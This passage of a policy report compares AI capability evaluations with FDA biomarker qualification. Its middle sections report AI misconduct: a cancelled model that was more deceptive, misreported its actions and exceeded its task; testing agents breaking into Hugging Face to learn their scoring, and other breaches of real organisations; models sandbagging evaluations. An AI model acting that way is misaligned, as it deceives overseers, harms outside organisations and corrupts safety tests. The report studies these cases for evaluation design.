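The decision depends on judgment as well as thresholds. Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the range that Anthropic called acceptable, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit. That caution was reasonable because the people with only the internet averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If they had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been 2.86, which is over the limit.

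The decision about Sonnet 4 is harder to follow. It scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, a result for which the system card prescribes more evaluation, and it beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic also relied on outside biosecurity specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already on sale with the lower protections.

The Opus 4 results may not have changed Anthropic's plans much. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which had improved somewhat on the biology tests, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready and to practice running them. If an evaluation changed the decision, it was probably the one on Sonnet 3.7.

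Nobody can observe what would have happened if Opus 4 had been released with ordinary protections. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear evidence that the leading models helped novices, but it was too small to show that the extra protections were unnecessary.

OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework. In June 2025 it described extra safeguards for biology as its models approached the "High" level. In February 2026 it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution according to the model's system card. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest level, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many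 well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

By 1 September the doubt had gone, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical. The evidence was better than in biology, because testers can check directly whether an attack on a test system works. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and these are only a few, so the rating still involved judgement.

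OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, delayed parts of its development, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It released the model on 3 September. But it is hard to tell how much of this the evaluation caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening safeguards: the Astra results and a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at the company Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* links a two-week pause in some training to the break-in.

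The evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI has further layers of protection. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by people defending systems against attack.

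A rating stops being useful for decisions once everyone expects it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI again rated its November models Critical in cybersecurity, which is unlikely to have surprised its safety team. GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for speeding up AI development was more informative because it was the first for one of OpenAI's public models.

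### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, which it had planned for October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond its task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report in the Wall Street Journal did not name.

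The rule linking these results to the decision is also unclear. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work, but the press accounts don't explain where the bar was. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

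This is still the best public example of an evaluation changing a decision, because OpenAI had a definite plan and abandoned it after the tests. Whether users are better off is unknown. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If OpenAI published both models' scores on the two evaluations, they would show whether the delay fixed the fault, but not what harm GPT-6.1 would have done to users.

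### Can outsiders follow the reasoning?

Critics complain that AI developers report impressive scores and then conclude that a model is safe, without saying which scores would have changed their minds. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 is among the most detailed, but it still has this problem in places. One test consists of unusual biology questions on which its makers expect human experts to score about 10%. Opus 4 averaged 45%, compared with 41% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had no passing score for the test, so it treated the similar results as weak evidence that the danger had not increased. It acknowledged that comparing each model with the previous one can hide when a model crosses an important threshold.

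Epoch AI found that outsiders mostly have to trust the results AI companies report. It also says companies have an incentive to test lightly, since finding a danger brings delays. Many companies had not tried the more demanding methods. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a trial of how much its model helps people, although Epoch AI mentions an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3.

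The companies have some reason to withhold details, because a full account of what a model can do might help an attacker. Epoch AI accepts this but doubts that it explains every omission, since publishing the range of possible scores in a trial would not help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic also admits that it is unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world, and says it has funded longer studies of laboratory skill.

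Epoch AI nevertheless considered the ASL-3 decision largely justified, because the evidence was inconclusive. Weak evidence is enough to conclude that a risk can't be ruled out, but not that a model is safe. The missing reasoning therefore matters most when a company releases a model under lighter protections, as with Sonnet 4. An outside auditor might be able to check reasoning that the company can't publish.

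### When the rule changes

An evaluation also becomes less useful for decisions if the developer weakens the rule that connects its result to an action. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. The version in force when Anthropic released Opus 4 had no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

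A larger change came in February 2026. Until then, the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause in such cases, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether an evaluation result leads to a pause can therefore now depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the new policy also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk.

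There are reasons to replace automatic pauses with a more flexible rule. If one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the pause may prevent little harm, and an unvalidated threshold may not justify an automatic pause. But a flexible rule makes it harder to establish afterwards that an evaluation affected the decision, because the developer can give a reason for either choice.

### When the evaluation does the damage

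Some medical tests injure patients, as when a biopsy causes an infection. AI evaluations can also harm organisations that have no part in them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The break-in therefore also made the agents' scores harder to trust.

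On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during a training run rather than an evaluation, Mint reports. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

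OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Evaluators often remove such safeguards to bring out a model's full ability, which makes the test more informative but also more dangerous. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI later cut off internet access before it resumed training its most capable models. Evaluators could also cut off access during tests, but they would then learn less about abilities that depend on the internet.

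### Ways to measure decision utility

Before the results arrive, developers could start by recording what they intend to do. Each member of the safety team would write down the probability that the model is dangerous, the safeguards they would choose, and the result that would change their mind. The Michigan researchers asked the same of doctors who had ordered a urogram. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer does this for 20 decisions and changes three after seeing the results. The evaluations would then have changed 15% of the decisions, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. However, a team that knows its choices will be public might record cautious ones, and the changes might not improve the decisions.

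Randomising what reviewers see would address that last problem. Researchers would give many reviewers the same file on a model, leaving one evaluation's result out of half the copies, and ask each reviewer which safeguards they would require. If some files described planted-case models and others harmless ones, the researchers would know which choices were right. If 80% of reviewers who saw the result would add safeguards to a dangerous model, compared with half of those who didn't, about 40 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The harmless models are needed because without them a reviewer who always demanded safeguards would always be right.

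The choice of which results to include can matter a great deal. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking from a different simulation, in which Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to TNW. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's test would probably trust Astra more than one who saw only the institute's.

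Back-testing means running a new evaluation on models already in use and comparing the results with what those models did. The decoy test is a small example. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in a real break-in, but OpenAI had designed the test around that incident, so it was likely to flag the model. A better check would use incidents the designers hadn't known about. Back-testing works best for common harms such as fraud, because developers have no record of catastrophes to compare with. Evaluators also have to allow for safeguards, which may have prevented a dangerous model from doing damage.

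When developers can't wait for any of these studies, they can estimate an evaluation's value by *decision analysis*. The table uses the earlier hypothetical test, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and again assumes that missing a danger is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless model. One unit of loss is the harm from restricting one harmless model.

| Chance of capability before testing | Best choice without the test | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss if the team follows the result |
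|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No extra safeguards | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5% | Add safeguards | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 20% | Add safeguards | 0.80 | 1.04 |

If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, most of the gain from evaluating it comes from catching dangers the team would have missed. At 5%, most of the gain comes from clearing harmless models the team would have restricted. At 20%, following the result is worse than ignoring it, because the occasional missed danger does more harm than all the needless restrictions the evaluation would prevent.

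The net gain from testing is its benefit minus any harm it causes. Suppose the evaluation has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that is as bad as missing a danger. This adds 0.50 to the expected loss, which is more than the test gains when the prior probability of danger is 1% (0.40) and most of what it gains when that probability is 5% (0.65).

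## How does a regulator qualify a biomarker, and has it worked?

AI developers decide for themselves what an evaluation result justifies, and critics may have to dispute the same evaluation with each new model. Drug companies may also have to defend the same biomarker repeatedly, so in 2007 the FDA began a voluntary qualification programme that let all companies rely on one review. Congress put the programme into law in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

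### The three submissions

An applicant is often a group of companies and academics. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Process*, it makes three submissions. RAPS's *Biomarker Qualification* reports an FDA official's account of what each should contain:

1. In the *letter of intent*, the applicant proposes a biomarker and a context of use. The FDA considers whether the biomarker could meet an unmet need in drug development.
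2. In the *qualification plan*, the applicant explains how well the measurement method works, summarises the finished studies and sets out the designs of those still to come.
3. In the *full qualification package*, the applicant submits all the evidence it has gathered.

The FDA can decline the letter or the plan. It then decides whether to accept the package for review, and then whether to qualify the biomarker. Once a biomarker is qualified, anyone may use it for the stated purpose in developing any drug, generally without the FDA reconsidering whether it is suitable, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*. The FDA also publishes its reviews of the evidence, so an applicant's competitors can benefit from the work.

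### What a context of use contains

One qualified biomarker is a panel of proteins in urine that rise when a drug damages the small tubes of the kidney. The FDA qualified it for use "in conjunction with traditional measures", in first-stage trials on healthy volunteers, and only "when there is an a priori concern" that the drug may cause this damage. The qualification therefore doesn't cover using the panel in place of the standard blood and urine tests, or in patients who already have kidney disease.

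The FDA may qualify a biomarker for a narrower use than applicants propose. In an early submission, researchers proposed a liver enzyme, glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), for detecting liver damage in healthy people and patients generally. The usual marker of liver damage, the enzyme ALT, also leaks from damaged muscle, so it can mislead doctors who are testing a drug in people with muscular dystrophy. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) limits GLDH to roughly that situation, where trial participants have high ALT because of muscle damage and doctors suspect that a drug may also be harming the liver. Doctors must continue the standard liver tests, and the FDA notes that nobody has studied GLDH in people with existing liver disease. A context of use for an AI evaluation would similarly name the decision, the kind of model and the conditions of testing.

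The context of use also places a biomarker in one of seven categories. The Kidney Health Initiative's *Biomarkers Reported to be Useful in AKI* (2022) matches these categories to uses in acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Some examples below come from it and others from the FDA's *List of Qualified Biomarkers*.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility or risk | Who may develop a disease? | Markers of who is prone to kidney injury after a procedure |
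| Diagnostic | Who has it now? | Galactomannan, a molecule from a fungus, for a serious lung infection |
| Monitoring | Is it getting better or worse? | Repeated tests during kidney injury |
| Prognostic | How will it develop? | Kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease |
| Predictive | Who will benefit from a treatment? | Markers of who will respond to a drug that prevents kidney injury |
| Response | Has the treatment had an effect? | A rise in bone density on an osteoporosis drug |
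| Safety | Is the treatment doing harm? | GLDH |

The same measurement can belong to several categories. Doctors have used bone density to diagnose osteoporosis for decades, but the FDA needed separate evidence before it would accept a rise in density as proof that a drug works.

### How much evidence is enough?

Congress required the FDA to publish a framework for the evidence needed to support biomarkers, according to notes in the U.S. Code, and the agency issued a draft in December 2018. The framework begins with the need for the biomarker and its context of use. The FDA then considers the benefit if the biomarker works and the risk if it misleads people, and asks for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

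The kidney panel has a fairly low-risk use. If the panel misses an injury, the standard tests may still find it, and the volunteers are no worse off than they would be without the panel. If it gives a false alarm, a company may lower the dose or abandon a good drug. A panel that replaced the standard tests would need stronger evidence, because nothing else would catch the injuries it missed. A biomarker that decides whether a drug goes on sale would need even stronger evidence, since a mistake could expose every later patient to a useless or harmful treatment.

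Whatever the use, reviewers examine the biological reason to expect a link between the biomarker and the outcome, the quality of the studies, whether independent data confirm the link, and how well the assay performs. The qualification still isn't tied to one product. According to an archived FDA page, the agency considers a biomarker separately from any particular test that measures it, but can't qualify a biomarker that nobody can measure reliably.

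### Acceptance in a single drug's file

Companies don't need qualification to use a biomarker. More often, a company includes its evidence in the FDA file for one drug, and the reviewers decide whether to accept the biomarker for that drug. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) compares the two routes. Acceptance in a drug's file can be faster because it follows the schedule of the drug's own trials, and it lets the company keep its data private. But the decision generally applies only to that drug, and if the drug fails, other researchers may never see the evidence on the biomarker.

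A biomarker can also become established without formal qualification if regulators repeatedly accept it. Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of measurements it accepts in place of a direct benefit to patients. According to *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022), the table covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group. A small number of qualified biomarkers therefore doesn't mean that drug developers use few biomarkers.

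### Why a correlation isn't enough

The measurements in that table are surrogate endpoints, and US law has two standards for them. A validated surrogate reliably predicts benefit and can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, on condition that the company runs further trials afterwards. For example, the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab won accelerated approval in 2023 because it reduced the protein amyloid in the brain, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. It won ordinary approval after a further trial.

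Bone density can fail as a surrogate for fractures. Women with denser bones have fewer fractures, but a drug that makes bones denser does not necessarily prevent them. In a trial that Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, 202 women with osteoporosis took either fluoride or a placebo for four years. Density in the lower spine rose by about 35% in the fluoride group, but that group had slightly more new spinal fractures than the placebo group (163 against 136) and three times as many fractures elsewhere (72 against 24).

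The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* explains what went wrong. Fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone, making it denser but more brittle. In women who had not taken fluoride, density did correlate with fractures, but the correlation reflected ordinary differences between their bones and couldn't show what would happen when a drug changed density in some other way.

In 2013 academics began a project called SABRE to find out how well a drug's effect on bone density predicts its effect on fractures. They pooled the records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomised trials. Each trial supplied one point on a graph, showing how much the drug raised density compared with the control group and how much it reduced fractures. For fractures of the spine and for other fractures, at least one measure of density had an R² above 0.65, meaning that the drugs' effect on that measure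 explained more than 65% of the variation between trials in their effect on fractures. This is a much stricter standard than the 25% that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested for checking a stand-in task in an AI uplift study.

This evidence is strongest for drugs that resemble those already tested. The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs either slow bone breakdown or stimulate bone growth. It also thinks today's animal tests would rule out a drug like fluoride. This is plausible, but a drug with a new mechanism would still need close attention.

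Trials that use a surrogate can also miss side effects because they enroll fewer people. Trials that count fractures typically need 10,000 to 16,000 people, while the Institute for Progress estimates that trials using bone density could need only 500 to 1,000. Merck tested its drug odanacatib in a fracture trial of more than 16,000 women. The drug worked, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis found more strokes among the women who took it. A trial of 1,000 people would probably have been too small to detect the increase.

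The FDA doesn't always hold surrogates to SABRE's standard. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counted about 194 uses of surrogates in cancer approvals between 1992 and 2019. In about a third of them, the FDA accepted the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often with weak or no evidence linking it to survival.

### The record up to July 2025

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the FDA's public database of qualification projects. By 1 July 2025, the programme had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers, none of them a surrogate endpoint. All eight had gone through the older voluntary process, and the last was qualified in 2018. About half of the accepted projects (30) had not got past the letter of intent, and four had dropped out.

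| Step | FDA's target | Median time | Projects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 43 |
| Applicant writes the plan | None | 32 months | 16 |
| FDA reviews the plan | 7 months | 14 months | 13 |

Published figures differ slightly. Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program*, a plain-language summary of the same analysis, gives 31 months for writing the plan. AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* gives a six-month target for reviewing it.

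Delays continued after the FDA set its targets in guidance in November 2020. The 12 letters submitted since then took a median of 13.4 months to review, compared with 5.1 months for earlier ones. Reviews of newer plans were a little faster than the overall median, at 11.9 months.

Applicants, rather than the FDA, account for most of the 32 months. That figure leaves out applicants who are still writing their plans or have given up, so the typical project probably takes longer. Plans for surrogate endpoints took a median of 47 months, though only four applicants had submitted one.

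### Three qualifications in late 2025

The FDA then qualified three tools in less than six weeks, starting with GLDH on 12 November 2025. It had received the full GLDH package on 2 December 2023, so the review took about 23 months, against a target of ten.

On 8 December the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, software that uses AI to score liver biopsies in trials for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree about these scores. In validation studies, pathologists who used the software agreed with an expert panel about as well as individual pathologists did without it. A pathologist still has to accept or reject each score. (The software is a tool for measuring patients, so its qualification is no precedent for qualifying an evaluation of an AI system.)

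The third was bone density, which the FDA qualified on 19 December. It was the first surrogate endpoint to complete the process. The qualified measure is the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, measured by a standard type of X-ray scan. Drug companies can now use it instead of counting fractures in late-stage trials of drugs for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The Institute for Progress had expected such trials to take less than 18 months, but trials that rely on this measure must follow patients for two years.

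SABRE took 12 years to reach this point. In March 2024, the ASBMR (2024), the society for bone researchers that helped support the project, announced that the FDA would rule within ten months, but the ruling took almost 21 months.

These approvals weaken the claim that nobody can complete the process, but they don't yet show that the programme is useful, which depends on how many companies use the qualified tools. Friends of Cancer Research cites a sister programme as a discouraging precedent. That programme qualifies questionnaires and other measures of how patients feel and function, but trials rarely use the qualified measures as their main endpoint.

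### Why the programme stalled

Complaints about the programme predate the current law. Drug companies were already asking for agreed standards of evidence in *Industry perspectives on biomarker qualification* (Lavezzari and Womack, 2015). Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, convened a working group in 2026 to diagnose the problem. The working group's members came largely from drug companies, which would gain from an easier process, and Collins and colleagues also work for Friends of Cancer Research. However, the diagnosis fits the history of SABRE, which the Institute for Progress studied separately.

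One cause is that the applicant bears the expense and effort while everyone benefits. SABRE ran for more than a decade on about $2 million, partly from small grants, including one from the National Dairy Council. A single late-stage trial that counts fractures often costs over $500 million. SABRE needed no new trials, but its leaders spent years finding old data and negotiating with the companies that owned it. The programme's five surrogate projects lend this explanation some further support. Only two had private sponsors, and both concerned liver stiffness, which is measured with technology the sponsor owned.

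Companies also can't be certain that qualification will be enough. The FDA has separate divisions for different diseases, and a company's reviewers may still ask for more evidence, especially near the edge of the context of use. A company may also be able to use a biomarker before it is qualified. In July 2025, five months before the FDA qualified bone density, it allowed the drug company Entera Bio to use bone density as the endpoint in its own late-stage trial. The Institute for Progress thinks that such private agreements defeat the purpose of the programme.

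The working group's other explanation is that qualification is all or nothing, while different parts of the evidence develop at different rates. Researchers may have a reliable assay years before they have proof that it predicts anything. They may also replace the assay with a better one while the clinical evidence is still sound. An applicant gets no formal recognition for a partial result and may have to repeat much of the process to extend a biomarker to a closely related use.

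### Proposals for qualification in tiers

The working group proposes four tiers of recognition:

1. *Tool validation*: the assay measures the biomarker reliably, so researchers can use it to collect data.
2. *Exploratory recognition*: early evidence makes the biomarker scientifically credible, and researchers can use it to form hypotheses.
3. *Development qualification*: clinical evidence links the biomarker to an outcome. Companies can use it across drug programmes for lower-risk purposes, such as choosing participants, but only within particular programmes for higher-risk ones.
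4. *Full qualification*: the evidence is strong enough for every company to use the biomarker for its stated purpose, including as a surrogate endpoint.

Applicants could enter at whichever tier their evidence supports. If the FDA had already accepted a biomarker for one drug, that would count as evidence for the third tier. At each tier, the FDA would ask for more evidence for riskier uses.

Congress would have to amend section 507 to create the tiers, because the law now provides for a single decision on a complete package, but the FDA could make other changes itself. It could agree with applicants in advance on the evidence needed to extend a context of use, publish its questions to applicants along with their answers, and instruct its divisions not to re-examine the evidence behind a qualified biomarker. The working group also wants dedicated funding, since companies pay the FDA fees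 for timely reviews of their drugs but not of biomarkers. *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* (Sutter, 2026) reported that the next renewal of the law on those fees could provide some.

Tiers would give applicants some recognition for partial evidence and make public some decisions the FDA now makes drug by drug. But companies and doctors might treat a third-tier biomarker as though it were fully qualified. This is a reasonable worry, because *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* found that, after approving a cancer drug on a surrogate, the FDA rarely demanded rigorous proof that patients benefited. Tiers would therefore work better if a biomarker lost its status when the promised evidence did not arrive.

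## What would a qualified AI evaluation look like?

When the FDA qualifies a biomarker, any company can rely on it for the stated use. No regulator has qualified an AI evaluation in this way. The example below was devised for this report, and all its figures are invented. It describes when a developer could use a low score on the laboratory-troubleshooting evaluation discussed earlier to rule out the need for stronger biological safeguards.

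### A context of use, written out

Developers may treat a score of 34% or less as grounds for releasing a general-purpose language model without stronger safeguards against novices who want to make a biological weapon, under these conditions:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 200 open-ended questions, which testers draw at random from a secret bank |
| Decision | Whether to release the model without biology filters, checks on users and tighter protection against theft |
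| Threat | People with at most an undergraduate science degree, who would need help at the laboratory bench; trained biologists need a separate evaluation |
| Kind of model | General-purpose models that people use through the developer's own service, not specialist biology models or models that anyone can download |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, the tools that users will have, the highest reasoning setting, extra training on practice questions, and at least 20 working days of effort |
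| Cut-off for clearance | 68 or fewer correct answers (34%), and biosecurity experts who red-team the model find no serious help |
| Indeterminate | 69 to 91 correct answers, or fewer if the model refused more than four questions or showed signs of failing on purpose |
| No clearance | 92 or more correct answers (46%) |
| Lapse | After 12 months, or sooner if questions leak, if better elicitation raises a cleared model's score by more than 5 points, or if a cleared model turns out to help novices |

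The cut-off is based on the assumption that earlier trials found no material help to novices from models that can answer fewer than 40% of such questions. A model with a true rate of 40% would average 80 correct answers out of 200 and would get 68 or fewer just under 5% of the time. A cut-off of 80 would clear that model about half the time. With the cut-off at 68, a model with a true rate of 30% would be cleared in about 90% of tests.

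After an indeterminate result, the developer keeps the stronger safeguards and may run one larger test of 800 new questions, which the model passes by scoring 35% or less. A model with a true rate of 40% would almost never pass that test, so allowing one retest adds little risk. If the developer could instead repeat the short test until the model passed, the same model would have nearly a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

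A cleared model also needs a new test if its developer trains it further or gives it new tools.

### The evidence file

A regulator would need evidence at each stage before accepting this context of use:

1. Rationale: biologists explain why a novice would need help with troubleshooting, and check that the questions cover the relevant techniques.
2. Analytical validity: at least two outside organisations get nearly the same scores for the same models, and experts measure the grader's errors on answers from models near the cut-off.
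3. Elicitation: testers show that their procedure recovers the full ability of planted-case models that researchers trained to underperform.
4. Clinical validity: trials with novices in real laboratories measure how much help models give, including weak models and models near the cut-off.
5. Decision utility: an experiment shows that reviewers choose safeguards better when they see the score.
6. Follow-up: the applicant retests cleared models as elicitation improves and reports any that helped someone cause harm.

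For the second stage, a single figure for the grader's agreement with experts isn't enough. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, tested an AI judge on 54 outputs from a small benchmark about conflicting and embedded instructions. The judge matched Reynolds' labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of label, but it matched none of the labels that marked an output as a safety risk. Most outputs were harmless, so a judge could score well by calling nearly everything harmless.

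The third stage may not be possible with current methods, since the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' exercise did badly at finding models that underperformed on purpose.

The fourth stage requires the most resources. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, that the evaluation clears 95% of harmless ones, and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A low score then justifies clearance only if the evaluation flags at least 64% of dangerous models. To be 95% confident of this, researchers would need to test seven models known to be dangerous and have the evaluation flag all seven. If 30% of new models were dangerous, the evaluation would need to flag all of roughly 70 such models.

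Hong and colleagues' trial found no clear benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025. Later models may help more, but a trial would have to show that for each one. For now, an applicant could probably complete only the first two stages of validation. Under the tiers that Friends of Cancer Research's working group proposed for biomarkers, the evaluation would then be recognized as a reliable measuring tool, but not as a basis for release decisions.

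### Raising an alarm and giving clearance

The same evaluation might qualify for a different use, which is to warn a developer that a model needs more safeguards. Suppose it flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and a developer should add safeguards when the chance that a model is dangerous is above about 2%.

| Use | Chance of danger before testing | After a high score | After a low score |
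|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Clearance | 5% | 24% | 2.3% |

In the first row, the developer would normally release the model without extra safeguards, and a high score is a good reason to add them. In the second row, the developer would normally add safeguards, and a low score does not lower the estimated risk enough to justify omitting them. The evaluation can therefore support a decision to add safeguards but not a decision to omit them.

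The two uses also depend on different evidence. Poor elicitation, refusals and deliberate underperformance lower a score, so they can cause a false clearance but not a false alarm. Leaked answers and cheating raise a score and can cause a false alarm. A false clearance exposes everyone to a dangerous model, while a false alarm mainly inconveniences biologists.

Low scores are arguably more informative than high ones. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their STREAM reporting standard with a fictional multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further testing. This reasoning is sound if the test elicited the model's full ability. Clearing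 a model therefore requires strong evidence about elicitation, while raising an alarm requires enough evidence of the test's relevance to justify precautions.

### Validity belongs to a use

Psychologists and educators have a general form of this rule. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which their American professional bodies publish jointly, treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use scores, not of the test itself. A reading test may be a good way to choose pupils for extra lessons and a bad way to decide who graduates, so it can only be judged valid for a particular decision.

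Reynolds applies the same rule to AI. The stated purpose of the 18-item benchmark is to diagnose faults in test items, graders and particular model set-ups. Certifying a model for release and ranking vendors would each be "a new interpretation and use requiring its own evidence".

This is very close to the biomarker rule, under which bone density needed separate evidence for diagnosis and for testing drugs. One difference is that psychologists treat validity as a matter of degree, whereas the FDA has to decide whether to qualify a biomarker. Another is that anyone can argue that a test is valid, but only the regulator's decision spares the next company from having to make the case again.

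A biomarker is also distinct from the assay that measures it, but a benchmark's questions usually both define the skill and measure it. Reynolds suggests how to separate the two. A change to the grader requires new evidence about the grading, and a new model version requires new evidence about behaviour, but neither necessarily undermines the other claims. In the worked example, a developer could replace the grader by showing that the new one gives the same marks to stored answers, without repeating the laboratory trials.

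### What existing standards require and leave out

STREAM is the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations. Its 28 criteria cover chemical and biological benchmarks, and each is scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. For full marks, developers must specify the threat, the score ranges that would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those ranges before the test. They must also describe what evidence would overturn their conclusion and how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. If details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can confirm that it has seen them. But STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation behind it is badly flawed.

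Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues, consists of 27 questions about any kind of AI evaluation. The questions cover the evaluation's purpose (guiding development, choosing between models, assessing readiness for release or advancing research), its known limitations, and how its makers checked that it measures what they intended. The sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists safety assessment among its unsuitable uses, which begins to define a context of use. However, many of the questions are optional, and none requires a cut-off or proof that the evaluation is good enough for its purpose.

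*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that organisations considering an AI product interview the people it will affect before choosing any tests. Its example is a rail operator that may use AI to rank job applicants. The interviews produce a "Context Brief" that records the likely uses, the decisions ahead, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed. The brief also distinguishes between questions that testers can answer from the system's outputs and questions that require watching people use it. By design, the brief does not set final metrics, so it would supply the first rows of a context of use but not the cut-off or the evidence file.

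#### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these developers can comply in other ways, and enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026.

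Developers who sign the code must make their evaluations accurate, relevant to the real world and reproducible. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, and the worked example uses that figure. It also covers the testers' qualifications and their access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

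The code is weakest on clinical validity. Developers may demonstrate real-world relevance by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, without measuring how often the evaluation is right. It also leaves developers to define the levels of risk they will accept.

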